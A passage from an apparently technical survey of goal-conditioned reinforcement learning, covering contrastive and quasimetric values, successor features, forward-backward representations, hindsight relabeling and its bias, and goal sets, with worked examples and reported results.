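The derivation assumes that an action always has the same outcome. Suppose the jump from cell 2 to cell 5 works only once in a hundred tries. The rule still treats it as a link of length 1, although an agent at cell 2 would do better to walk. The triangle inequality also holds only for optimal behaviour. A half-trained agent may be able to walk from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5, but still fail to get from 1 to 5. A quasimetric network can't represent that failure, which helps it combine the two halves into one route. But Wang and colleagues note that this also makes the network poorly suited to standard algorithms, which have to represent the values of imperfect policies during training. With the new training rule, their method beat the best earlier one by more than 37% on a set of mazes with pre-recorded data.

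### Learning values by telling futures apart

Contrastive learning estimates goal-conditioned values without bootstrapping. In the density form that Eysenbach and colleagues use, values are probability densities, which a classifier can estimate. The method pairs a state and action from a recorded attempt with a state from k steps later in the same attempt, where k is drawn with probability proportional to γᵏ. It also samples states from other attempts, and a network called the critic learns to pick out the state that actually followed.

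Suppose cell 5 makes up 20% of all later states in the data, but 60% of those that follow a step right from cell 4 and 10% of those that follow a step left. The best possible critic recovers the ratio of each action's percentage to the overall 20%, which is 3 for right and 0.5 for left. Since both percentages are divided by the same 20%, the ratios rank the actions for that goal in the same order as the discounted occupancy does.

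Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a common version. One network maps a state and action to a point x(s, a), another maps a goal to a point y(g), and the critic's score is minus the distance between them:

f(s, a, g) = −‖x(s, a) − y(g)‖.

For each goal gᵢ in a batch, the critic has to identify the state and action that led to it, and the loss is

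−log [ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sⱼ, aⱼ, gᵢ) ].

This brings x(s, a) close to the goals that tend to follow and moves it away from the rest. The policy then learns to choose actions with high scores.

The critic learns how often a goal followed in the data, which depends on the policy that produced the data. If the agent wandered at random, cell 5 will look further away than it is by the shortest route. Wang and colleagues tested this with recordings of random driving in a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They divided the states into a 160 × 160 grid, for which they could compute the optimal distances. Their quasimetric method recovered these distances, while the contrastive critic roughly estimated the distances under random driving. The problem is smaller when the agent collects new data with its latest policy, because the data improve as the agent does.

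Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues (2026), in *SVL*, also avoid bootstrapping, but they predict when the agent will arrive. Under the step cost, the value is

V(s, g) = −Σₜ γᵗ Pr(T > t),

where T is again the arrival time. For route A in the shelf example, the probability is 1 for the first 10 steps and 0.1 from then on, which gives the same value as before. An attempt that runs out of time after 50 steps is still useful, since it shows that T is greater than 50. Medical statisticians treat patients who are still alive at the end of a study in the same way. The method assumes that the cut-off has nothing to do with how the attempt was going, so Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues leave catastrophic failures, such as a fall that ends the attempt, to future work.

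### Results in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work reports results on OGBench, a benchmark that Seohong Park and colleagues released in 2024. It has 85 datasets across eight types of environment, and the agent must learn from recorded behaviour alone. In *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kilic, Drexel and colleagues (2026) describe three bodies that have to get through OGBench's mazes: a point that moves in two dimensions, a four-legged "ant" with 8 degrees of freedom and a humanoid with 21. The researchers changed four standard methods, including the quasimetric method, so that the policy chooses from a learned list of short skills instead of setting every joint at every step. This improved results on most of their tasks, which suggests that part of the difficulty is turning accurate values into movements.

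Long tasks remain the main difficulty. In *Scaling Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multistep Quasimetric Distances*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2026) combine a quasimetric network with estimates from many recorded steps at once, so that information doesn't have to travel back one step at a time. They report better results than earlier methods on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps, including tasks where the agent sees only images. They also used the method on a real robot arm, where it joined pieces of different recordings into one longer behaviour. They say no earlier method of this kind had done that end to end from unlabelled images.

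When the agent collects its own data, the size of the network matters a great deal. Most work in reinforcement learning uses networks of two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, a 2025 paper by Kevin Wang and colleagues, trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers and reported scores 2 to 50 times higher than with shallow networks on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. The agents had no demonstrations or hand-written rewards. The upper figure needs some care, because a fiftyfold improvement on a capped score is possible only if the shallow network scored 2% of the maximum or less.

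Swaminathan and colleagues kept the standard depth, at which standard contrastive learning reached the goal in 18% of attempts in a large ant maze and never in a humanoid maze. They then changed how the policy receives its goal. Raw coordinates ignore walls, as straight-line distance does, but the critic has already learned something about the way around them. They gave the policy the direction and distance to the goal in the critic's own space. Their full method, which also chooses intermediate targets during training, raised success on an easy pushing task from 4% to 55%. In the humanoid maze, success rose from 0% to 8%, but the margin of error was larger than the improvement. In a task where the ant has to move a ball to a target, success fell from 23% to 13%.

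In their results on a harder pushing task, the version without intermediate targets reached the goal more often than the version with them (69% of attempts compared with 48%), but spent fewer steps there (247 out of 1,000 compared with 281).

### Adding goals together

An agent with a good value function for every goal knows a lot about its surroundings. Ideally, that knowledge would also cover objectives that aren't single goals, such as "get to cell 5 but avoid cell 3".

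For a fixed policy, it is easy to get from goals to other rewards. Let M(s, s′) be the policy's discounted occupancy of state s′ when it starts from s, which is its value under the occupancy reward for s′. If the reward depends only on the state, the value is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. This is linear in the reward. If we add two reward functions, the values add too. In the corridor, a policy that starts in cell 2, walks to cell 5 and stays there has occupancies of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 7.29 for cells 2 to 5. Suppose cell 5 pays 1 per step and cell 3 costs 1 per step. The policy is worth 7.29 − 0.9 = 6.39.

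For each goal, a universal value function stores the value of the policy that pursues that goal, not these occupancies, so entries for different goals describe different policies. Suppose cells 1 and 5 each give a reward of 1 per step and the agent stands in cell 3. The value for each goal is 8.1, and the two values sum to 16.2, but no policy can get a return above 8.1 because the agent can't walk both ways at once.

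In that example the total is wrong but does no harm, since it still sends the agent to one of the two ends. With the penalty on cell 3, adding up the stored values also produces the wrong behaviour:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value for goal 5 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Stored value for goal 3 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 8.10 |
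| Goal 5 minus goal 3 | −1.54 | −1.71 | −1.90 | 0.00 | 1.90 |
| True best value | 5.75 | 6.39 | 7.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

An agent in cell 2 that follows the third row moves left, because −1.54 is better than −1.90, then stays in cell 1 forever and earns nothing. The best policy walks through cell 3 and earns 6.39. The stored value for goal 3 is the value of going to cell 3 and staying there, which is 9 from cell 2. An agent walking to cell 5 only passes through cell 3, which lowers its return by 0.9.

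Summing action values can also lead to the wrong action when no weight is negative. If cells 1, 3 and 5 each give a reward of 1 per step, an agent in cell 1 should stay there, for a return of 10. But the summed action values are 23.2 for staying and 23.8 for moving right, so the agent leaves for another cell with the same reward and gets a return of 9.1.

### Successor features

In the penalty example, the agent needed an estimate of how much time the policy for goal 5 spends in cell 3. Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, store this kind of information. A designer chooses a list of features f(s) for every state. For each policy, the agent learns ψ(s), the expected discounted sum of the features from s onward. If a reward can be written as a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w · f(s), the policy's value for that reward is w · ψ(s), with no further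 learning.

With one feature per cell, ψ is the list of occupancies. From cell 2, the policy for goal 5 has ψ = (0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 7.29), the policy for goal 1 has (9, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the policy for goal 3 has (0, 1, 9, 0, 0). For the reward with w = (0, 0, −1, 0, 1), their values are 6.39, 0 and −9. The agent picks the stored policy with the highest value and takes its first step, which is to the right. Under a rule called generalised policy improvement, the agent repeats this comparison in every state, and the resulting policy is never worse than the best stored policy.

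In the corridor, this solves the problem completely, because the best policy for any set of cell rewards is to walk to some cell and stay there, and the agent already has a policy for reaching each of the five cells. On an open floor, the stored policies may not be enough. The shortest route to the exit may cross a puddle, and if every stored policy takes the shortest route to its own goal, there may be none that goes around it. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) extends the set of policies by training one network that takes a description of the policy as an input, much as a universal value function takes a goal.

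The features also limit which rewards the method can represent. Suppose the only features are a constant and the agent's position along the corridor, and the goal is to stand in the middle, cell 3. The best weighted sum of these features for a reward of 1 in cell 3 is 0.2 in every cell, so the agent has no reason to prefer the middle to any other cell.

### Forward-backward representations

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier, in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021), found a way to learn the features and the policies together. They index a family of policies by a vector z and train two networks, F and B, so that for every z

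M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′).

Here M is the discounted occupancy of s′ after the agent takes action a in s and follows policy z from then on, and ρ(s′) is how often s′ appears in the training data. F describes where the agent is likely to go, and B describes how it could have got to s′, hence the name forward-backward representation. Policy z always takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z) · z, and training uses no reward.

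When somebody supplies a reward function R, the agent computes one vector from the data,

z_R = Σ ρ(s) · R(s) · B(s),

and follows the policy with that index. To see why this works, put the approximation of M into the formula for the value of a fixed policy. The value of action a under policy z comes out as F(s, a, z) · z_R. For z = z_R, this is the very quantity that the policy maximises. It therefore always picks the best action according to its own values for R, which is the condition for an optimal policy. A single goal is the special case z = B(g), so a universal value function is contained in the same two networks.

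The argument is exact only if the factorisation is exact. The occupancy table for any policy in the corridor has five independent rows, so an exact factorisation needs at least five numbers per cell in both F and B. In general, it needs as many numbers per state as there are states. Practical systems use far fewer, so they lose some of the distinctions between rewards. The agent also needs data that cover the relevant states, and someone still has to supply the reward, at least by scoring each state in a sample.

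Touati, Ollivier and Jérémy Rapin measured the loss in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022). On simulated control tasks with good training data, forward-backward agents performed about 85% as well as agents trained on each reward separately. Edoardo Cetin, Touati and Ollivier later traced part of the imprecision to the computation of z_R, which reduces every reward to a weighted sum of fixed features. They proposed using features that depend on one another to describe the task in finer detail.

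In 2025, Andrea Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues applied a version of the method to a simulated humanoid, adding recordings of human movement to keep the policies close to the way people move. The same trained network can follow a given movement, reach a pose or maximise a reward. Harshit Sikchi and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, let pretrained agents of this type practise on a new reward. A few tens of attempts improved their performance by 10 to 40%, so an agent's initial policy can be well short of what it could achieve with a little practice.

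## Learning from goals reached by accident

Training a universal value function requires examples of success. These are easy to get in the corridor, because one walk from end to end passes through every cell. They are harder to get with a robot arm. An untrained arm moves more or less at random, so if the target is one particular spot above a shelf, it may make thousands of attempts without getting the cup there once. Under the step cost, every step of those attempts earns −1. In this situation, called the sparse-reward problem, all actions look equally bad and the Bellman update passes back nothing useful.

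One remedy is to write a more informative reward, but that can take a lot of work. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, mention a cost function for stacking one brick on another that had five terms, all needing careful weighting. They proposed learning from failures instead. If a hockey player shoots at the net and the puck passes to the right of it, the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

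### Replaying a failure as a success

Hindsight relabeling turns this observation into an algorithm:

1. Give the agent a goal g, let it act, and store each step as (s, a, s′, g).
2. For each stored step, pick a state that the agent reached later in the same attempt.
3. Use the goal map φ to find the goal g′ which that state achieves.
4. Make a copy of the step with g′ in place of g, and recompute its reward.
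5. Train on the original and the copy with an off-policy algorithm.

The algorithm has to be off-policy, as in Horde, because the agent chose its actions for g and not for g′.

Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrated the method with a puzzle. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. Suppose there are four bits, the agent starts at 0000, and its target is 1111:

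| State before | Bit flipped | State after | Reward for 1111 | Reward for 0110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1st | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 1000 | 3rd | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| 1010 | 1st | 0010 | −1 | −1 |
| 0010 | 2nd | 0110 | −1 | 0 |

The attempt fails completely at the commanded goal, but it counts as a success with two wasted moves if the goal is relabeled as 0110, the state the agent reached. After enough relabeled attempts, a network can learn to flip the bits that differ from the goal, which also works for targets the agent has never reached.

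With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ possible rows. An agent that ignores its target has at best about a 1 in 20 trillion chance of hitting it in a 50-step attempt. Rewarding the agent for visiting new states doesn't help much, because there are too many of them. In the experiment, a standard deep Q-learning algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, while the same algorithm with relabeling easily solved it up to 50.

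### Three tasks for a robot arm

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. The arm had to push a box to a target on a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, or lift a box to a target in the air. The reward was 0 if the object was within a fixed distance of the target and −1 otherwise. Attempts continued after the object reached the target, so this reward is the occupancy reward minus 1, and the arm had to leave the object at the target.

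Without relabeling, the learning algorithm solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rare states led to some progress on sliding but none on the others. With relabeling, the arm learned all three almost perfectly. The test was fairly generous, since the objects were 5 cm wide and an attempt counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. To help the arm learn lifting, the researchers started half of the training attempts with the box already in the gripper, but they later found this unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

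They also compared four ways of choosing the new goal. The simplest uses the final state of the attempt. The others pick k random states from later in the same attempt, from anywhere in the attempt, or from all of training so far. Every method except picking from all of training solved pushing and lifting almost perfectly, but only picking later states did the same for sliding. That method worked best with k = 4 or 8. Above 8, performance fell because too few training examples still had their original goals.

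Most surprisingly, the arm failed at all three tasks, with or without relabeling, when the researchers replaced the yes-or-no reward with several rewards based on the object's distance from the target. They suggest that this happened because these rewards measure something different from success at the end of the attempt, and because they penalize early mistakes. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box, since pushing it the wrong way earned a lower reward than leaving it alone. The robot at the wall had a similar problem. The researchers tried only simple distance formulas, and a more careful design might have worked.

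They moved the lifting policy from the simulator to a real robot, which located the box with a camera. The policy succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

### What relabeling assumes

Relabeling depends on three properties of the task:

- **The goal does not affect the dynamics.** This would fail if, for example, a colleague read the arm's instructions and cleared the shelf it was aiming for. A recording made for the upper shelf would then give the wrong idea of what would have happened on the way to the lower one.
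- **The training program can recompute success.** With a goal map and a tolerance, this takes one line of code. If a person judged each attempt by eye, somebody would have to judge it again for every new goal.
- **Every state achieves some known goal.** For positions, the goal map supplies it. It takes more work to find a suitable goal if goals are sets of states or sentences.

With a single arbitrary reward function, the algorithm has no other goal to swap in. Suppose the arm's only task is to place cups without jerky motion, and it drops one. Replaying the recording always gives the same reward, because there is no other task in which dropping a cup there would count as a success. The algorithm can still learn what not to do from the attempt, but it can learn that from most early attempts.

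Andrychowicz and colleagues repeated their experiments with the same commanded goal in every attempt, and relabeling still helped a great deal. The arm learned faster when the commanded goals varied, though, so the researchers recommend training on many goals even if only one matters.

### From goals to families of rewards

*Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) extended relabeling to objectives that are not target states. The method needs a family of reward functions r(s, a | z), where the parameter z selects one member. For the arm, z could set the weights on speed, energy use and distance from obstacles. The policy receives z as an input, as it would receive a goal.

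When the goal is a target position, the goal map gives a new goal that the attempt certainly achieved. A general family of reward functions has no such map, so the algorithm has to search for the task that the attempt suits best. It can't just choose the task with the highest total reward, because a task that gave an extra point on every step would always be chosen, whatever the agent had done.

Li and colleagues therefore compare each attempt with earlier attempts. They draw K candidate tasks at random and score both the new attempt and the N most recent attempts on each. The new label is the task on which the new attempt beats the largest share of the others. Suppose the arm was assigned a task that rewards speed but moved slowly and gently. The attempt might beat 20% of earlier attempts on that task and 95% on a task that rewards low energy use, so it becomes an example for the low-energy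 task. The algorithm breaks ties by picking the task on which the attempt most exceeded the prediction of the agent's value function. A version that needs less computation uses only this last comparison, but it depends more on accurate value estimates.

The idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which is used to infer the reward function that an expert's behaviour maximises. Here there is no expert, and the best label may still describe a mediocre attempt. Relabeling an attempt with the goal it reached always makes it a success, but an attempt relabeled in this wider sense is only better than most of the agent's other attempts so far. Li and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including following a path, running in different ways, and reaching a point while saving energy and avoiding an obstacle. They report better final performance than standard relabeling methods,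 with as little as 20% of the experience.

Relabeling requires many tasks with the same dynamics and a way to tell which of them an attempt was useful for. The tasks don't have to be target states, but target states meet both requirements with almost no extra work, whereas a designer has to supply a family of rewards.

### The hindsight bias

Relabeling sets the new goal after the outcome is known, which can distort the agent's estimates when the outcome depends on luck. For example, an agent that learned only from winning lottery tickets would conclude that buying tickets is a reliable way to make money.

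Blier and Ollivier analysed the problem by adding an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Suppose there are ten states and the agent wants to reach state 7. The jump gets there with probability 0.1, and otherwise the attempt fails. Every later state is the one the agent landed in, so relabeling always makes that state the new goal, and every relabeled jump counts as a success.

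The original examples lower the estimate, but not by enough. Suppose the agent has jumped 1,000 times, 100 times for each commanded goal. The 100 jumps with goal 7 include 10 successes. About 100 of the 1,000 jumps landed in state 7, whatever their goal, and with k = 4 each of these adds four relabeled successes. The training data for goal 7 then contain 500 examples, of which 410 are successes, so the estimated chance of success is 0.82.

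The agent also knows a route that reaches state 7 in exactly five steps. If the step into the goal pays 1, as in the corridor, this route is worth γ⁴. At γ = 0.9, that is 0.656. The correct value of the jump is 0.1, so the agent should walk. With an estimate of 0.82, it jumps, and it fails nine times out of ten. The outcome depends on the discount factor and on how many relabeled copies the algorithm makes:

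| Relabeled copies per original | Estimated chance of success for the jump | The jump beats the five-step route if γ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.562 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.861 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.952 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.974 |

If the agent trained on relabeled copies alone, the estimate would be 1 and the agent would prefer the jump at any discount factor below 1. If it also trained on the original data, a discount factor close to 1 would keep it on the five-step route, but it would still prefer the jump to a long enough sure route. At γ = 0.98 and k = 4, which Andrychowicz and colleagues used for their robot, it would prefer the jump to any sure route of 11 steps or more. With the correct value of 0.1, it would prefer the jump only to sure routes of at least 115 steps.

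More data doesn't solve the problem, because further jumps add successes and failures in the same proportions. The problem gets worse as the number of states grows. With 1,000 states, the true chance falls to 0.001, but the estimate is still 0.80.

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derived a general formula for the distortion. Let f be the probability that relabeling picks the goal g′. In simplified notation,

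p(s′ | s, a, g′) = p(s′ | s, a) · f(g′ | s′) / f(g′ | s, a).

The left side is how often s′ follows s and a in the training data for goal g′, and p(s′ | s, a) is how often it really does. The chance that relabeling will pick state 7 is 0.1 before a jump and 1 after the agent lands there. The ratio is 10, so a landing with a true probability of 0.1 looks certain in the training data for that goal.

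In a deterministic environment, the state and action already determine s′, so seeing s′ adds no information, the two values of f are equal, and the ratio is 1. Blier and Ollivier prove that relabeling is unbiased in this case, provided that the agent can reach every state from every other and sometimes tries every action. These conditions ensure that every combination of state, action and goal turns up in training. If the number of states is also finite, learning can settle only at the correct values. For the jump, they prove that wherever learning settles, the estimate is too high for every goal and every state in which the agent isn't frozen.

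The deterministic theorem helps explain why relabeling works so well in robot simulators, where the same action in the same state usually has the same result. Relabeling can also work when there is some randomness. Blier and Ollivier also tested a point that moves along several axes with a little random noise at every step. Relabeling still learned faster than the unbiased alternatives there, and it failed only when they added the jump. Similarly, Schramm and colleagues found that the overestimates for a simulated car grew as the noise increased. The bias is most harmful when one action offers a small chance of quick success and a large chance of lasting failure.

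Generalized Hindsight also chooses its label after seeing the outcome, so it should favour lucky attempts for the same reason.

### Two corrections and their costs

Schramm and colleagues keep relabeling but change how much each example counts. They mix relabeled goals with goals drawn at random, without regard to the outcome. If a share α of the goals comes from the random draw, each example gets the weight

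W = f(g′ | s, a) / [α f(g′ | s, a) + (1 − α) f(g′ | s′)].

Suppose α is 0.5 and there are 100 jumps with goal 7 in the training data. The 50 relabeled ones are all hits. Of the other 50, about 5 are hits and 45 are misses. Without weights, the jump seems to work 55% of the time. The formula gives each hit a weight of 0.18 and each miss a weight of 2. The 55 hits then count as 10 and the 45 misses as 90, which gives the correct estimate of 10%.

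In a real task f is unknown, so the agent has to learn it. This is a separate prediction problem, because f depends on where the policy is likely to go. The method therefore gives the value function two goals, one that the policy pursues and one that determines the reward, and relabels only the second. An earlier correction, Bias-Corrected HER, tried to calculate the weights directly. Schramm and colleagues argue that its proof is wrong because it assumes that the next state is independent of the relabeled goal, when the dependence between them is what causes the bias.

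Their experiments show the bias in practice. A simulated car trained with ordinary relabeling learned to run a red light, while the car trained with weights waited. A robot that threw a ball, with a 50% chance of wind, hit its target 75% of the time with weights and 55% without. A wheeled robot had a short path that was sometimes blocked. It drove into the obstacle repeatedly with ordinary relabeling, but with weights it hit the obstacle once and went around. In simulation, it succeeded about 50% of the time with ordinary relabeling and nearly 100% with weights. The physical robot succeeded in 4 out of 10 trials with ordinary relabeling and 6 out of 10 with weights, which is too few trials to show much.

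On standard robot-arm tasks, where ordinary relabeling is unbiased, the weighted version did equally well. It needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. Very large or small weights also make learning unstable, so Schramm and colleagues limit their range, which reintroduces some of the bias. The proof also assumes that the state contains everything relevant. In the ball-throwing task, the state did not include the wind, which stayed the same throughout an attempt and which the robot could not observe. The method still did better than ordinary relabeling there, but it underestimated the chance of reaching the goal.

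Blier and Ollivier's correction replaces relabeling with their density form of the reward, which they call infinitely sparse. Their algorithm has two parts. It raises the value of the goal that the agent has just achieved, and it separately updates a goal that it draws without looking at the outcome. Take the jump again, and suppose the attempt ends on landing. Each time the agent lands in state 7, the entry q for goal 7 rises by a small amount η. Each time the random draw picks goal 7, the entry shrinks by a fraction η of itself. Both happen a tenth of the time, so the entry settles where

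η/10 = ηq/10,

which gives q = 1. The entries are densities relative to a uniform draw from ten goals, so dividing by ten gives the correct probability of 0.1.

This method needs no weights and is unbiased in random environments, but learning is slow and noisy. The agent quickly learns the value of being at a goal, but that value spreads to other states only through the random draws, and most goals drawn this way have little to do with what the agent was doing. The network also has to represent very high values near the goal and very low ones everywhere else. Schramm and colleagues saw its estimates climb without limit until a nearby goal happened to be drawn, then crash back to zero. In Blier and Ollivier's tests, the algorithm handled the sharp change in value near the goal but failed to learn to push a box, a task that agents learn easily with ordinary relabeling.

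### Updating every goal at once

If the list of goals is finite, the agent can use each step to update its estimates for every goal, as with Kaelbling's table. This also removes the source of the hindsight bias, since nobody has to pick a goal after seeing the outcome. In the jump example, each jump is a hit for one goal and a miss for the other nine. After 1,000 jumps, the data for goal 7 contain about 100 hits and 900 misses, so the estimate is right without correction.

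The obstacle is computation, because a universal value function takes one goal at a time and updating 512 goals requires 512 copies of every step. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) avoids the copies by moving the goal from the network's input to its output. Its network, LEO, takes only the state and returns a table with a value for each pair of goal and action. One pass through the network updates the whole table. To pursue a goal, the agent looks up the values for that goal and takes the action with the highest value. The design resembles Horde, except that the demons share most of one network.

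With 512 goals, LEO trained only 34% more slowly than an agent that updated just its commanded goal. Copying every step for every goal was 264 times slower than LEO, too slow to include in the comparison of results.

They tested LEO on a goal-conditioned version of Craftax, a game in which the agent collects materials, makes tools and descends into dungeons. Each attempt takes place in a newly generated world, and the agent sees only part of it. The agent will never see the same view twice, so target states make little sense as goals. The goals are instead conditions that the program can check from what the agent sees, such as standing next to a tree, holding exactly five pieces of wood or owning a diamond pickaxe. One state can satisfy many of these conditions, while ordinary hindsight relabeling assumes that each state achieves a single goal. For comparison, the researchers adapted relabeling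 to this setting and tuned it.

In the full game, LEO achieved a clearly higher average success rate over the 512 goals than agents that learned only from their commanded goals. Those agents had few successes to learn from because most attempts never reached the commanded goal. Relabeling improved on them only slightly. When the researchers varied the number of goals, a standard single-goal learner got steadily worse as the number grew, while LEO's performance stopped falling at about 150 goals.

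LEO did worse on easy goals. A network that is given its goal from the start can devote all its computation to that goal, while LEO computes values for all 512 goals and uses only one row. In a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, both the standard single-goal learner and Q-learning with relabeling beat LEO.

Matthews and colleagues then trained LEO together with an ordinary goal-conditioned network on the same experience. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted average of their values. The two networks complemented each other in learning to collect coal, which the ordinary network never learned by itself. LEO learned it early, though not well, when the agent picked up coal while pursuing something else. This let the agent succeed occasionally when coal was the commanded goal, and the ordinary network learned from these successes and overtook LEO. Another version, which trains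 a separate policy to imitate LEO's choices, had the best average success rate in both games, although its lead in the simpler one was small.

Much of the full game is still too hard for the agent that averages the two networks. After a billion steps, it made a stone pickaxe in 87% of attempts, collected coal in 57%, and reached the first dungeon level in 20%. Its success rate for making an iron pickaxe or reaching the second level was 0%.

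LEO also needs the reward for every goal on every step, and a list of goals short enough to fit in the network's output. Coordinates form an infinite set, so the researchers replaced each target position with the nearest point on a grid when they tested LEO in two mazes with a simulated four-legged robot. LEO beat the other methods in the smaller maze and roughly matched the best of them in the larger one. Because the robot's actions are continuous, the policy needed a separate update for each goal, which cut training speed by about 70%. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, so this approach is manageable for two coordinates but can't cover goals such as camera images.

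## What a goal picks out: full states, features, sets of states and images

A goal can be a target position, a condition such as owning a diamond pickaxe, or a camera image. These goals leave different parts of the state unspecified. We can compare them by writing down each one's goal set, the set of all states that count as success.

| Kind of goal | What the user supplies | Goal set |
|---|---|---|
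| Full state | A complete state g | Only g itself |
| Feature | A value g for part of the state | Every s with φ(s) = g |
| Predicate | A yes-or-no test c | Every s that passes c |
| Observation | An image o | Every s that looks like o to the camera |

In practice, full-state, feature and observation goals also need a tolerance.

For the arm, a full-state goal includes the joint angles and velocities, so placing the cup perfectly with the elbow in a different position counts as a failure. A feature goal that specifies only the cup's three coordinates is met by any arm pose that puts the cup there. The goal map gives each state exactly one value, so no state can meet two different feature goals.

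Predicates can overlap, since "the cup is upright on the upper shelf" and "the gripper is empty" may both be true of the same state. Neither specifies a single target position. Any state that produces the same image satisfies an observation goal. The arm's pose therefore matters if the arm is in the image, but nothing outside the frame affects whether the goal is met.

Predicates are the most general of the four kinds of goal, because "the state equals g" and "the camera shows o" are also yes-or-no tests. The other three kinds are popular because any recorded state, feature value or image can be used as a goal for relabeling.

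### The cost of matching everything

OGBench often uses the complete state as the goal, so nobody has to decide which parts matter. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) measures the downside of this choice. In one OGBench task, a robot arm has to move a cube to a target position. The state is a list of 28 numbers, of which 12 describe the arm's joints, 7 its hand and 9 the cube. The benchmark's success test uses only the three numbers for the cube's position and allows an error of 4 cm. An agent trained on full-state goals learns to match the other 25 as well.

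Their method, Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling, adds a binary query q to the goal. The query has a 1 for each number that counts and a 0 for each number that doesn't. A state s succeeds if

(1/n) Σ qᵢ (sᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε,

where g is a reference state, the sum runs over the 28 numbers, and n is the number of 1s in the query. A query of all 1s gives the full-state goal, and a query with three 1s can give the cube's position.

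The method uses the fact that an agent that reaches a state has also reached every goal set containing that state. If a state has 28 numbers, each recorded state is an example of success for 2²⁸ − 1 queries, or about 268 million. Full-state relabeling uses only one of them. The method picks a recorded step and a reference state as usual, then draws a random query and recomputes success for it. It also replaces the numbers left out of the query with learned placeholders in the goal input, so the network can't use them. The rest of the learning algorithm stays the same. Since the query is an input, a user can later change what counts as success without retraining.

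Across five manipulation tasks and five learning algorithms, agents succeeded in an average of 24.5% of attempts with full-state goals and 55.0% with queries. Agents trained only on the features in the official success test reached 60.6%, but this method requires knowing those features in advance. As a control, Vélez García and colleagues used PointMaze, where the state contains almost nothing beyond what the success test checks. The three versions scored 47.2%, 47.5% and 47.6% there, which supports the explanation that irrelevant numbers in the state cause the difference on the manipulation tasks.

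Individual results vary widely around the averages. In a maze with the four-legged ant, queries lowered success from 82% to 54% with one algorithm and from 61% to 30% with another. Training on the ant's position alone raised success slightly above the original rates, to 91% and 65%, so the drop seems to come from learning many queries at once, not from ignoring the legs. Vélez García and colleagues list interference between queries as a possible limitation of the method.

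They also tested one trained network on several definitions of success in the cube task. An attempt counted as a success if it met the definition at any point.

| What has to match | Full-state goals | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 93% | 100% |
| Position of a lifted cube | 65% | 99% |
| Hand position | 78% | 98% |
| Hand position and rotation | 72% | 99% |
| Hand position, rotation and gripper opening | 59% | 85% |
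| Cube rotation | 58% | 57% |
| Cube position and rotation | 52% | 29% |

Full-state goals do reasonably well in this table because a robot that matches the whole reference state also matches any part of it. Queries made no difference for the cube's rotation, and they did much worse when both position and rotation had to match. Possible reasons include too few suitable recordings and interference between the active numbers.

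The formula for success averages over the active numbers, so adding irrelevant ones gives less weight to the error in the cube's position. If everything else matches perfectly and ε stays the same, a full-state goal accepts a cube about three times as far off target as a query for position alone does. A designer would have to shrink ε to compensate.

A query also can't describe every goal set, because it only selects which numbers in a single reference state count. It can't express "the cup is on either shelf" or "the cup is not on the floor". If only the cup's height counts, a cup at shelf height but past the end of the shelf passes the test. Reaching a state is evidence for these sets too, but someone has to supply a test for each set and a way to describe the set to the network.

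### Goals built from logical facts

Classical planning has a language for such descriptions. A state is a set of atoms, which are simple facts such as ON(a, b), meaning that block a is on block b. A goal is also a set of atoms, and a state satisfies the goal if it contains all of the goal's atoms, whatever other atoms it contains.

*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) compares three ways of relabeling attempts in this language. Suppose the commanded goal is a tower with b₁ on b₂, b₂ on b₃ and b₃ on b₄. The attempt ends with b₂ on b₃ and, elsewhere on the table, b₇ on b₈ and b₈ on b₉.

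- Full-state relabeling makes every fact about the table part of the new goal, including which blocks have nothing on top of them.
- Subset relabeling keeps the largest part of the original goal that came true, which is ON(b₂, b₃).
- Lifted relabeling replaces the names in the original goal with variables and looks for the largest matching pattern. Here the pattern is "X on Y and Y on Z, all different", so the new goal is ON(b₇, b₈) and ON(b₈, b₉).

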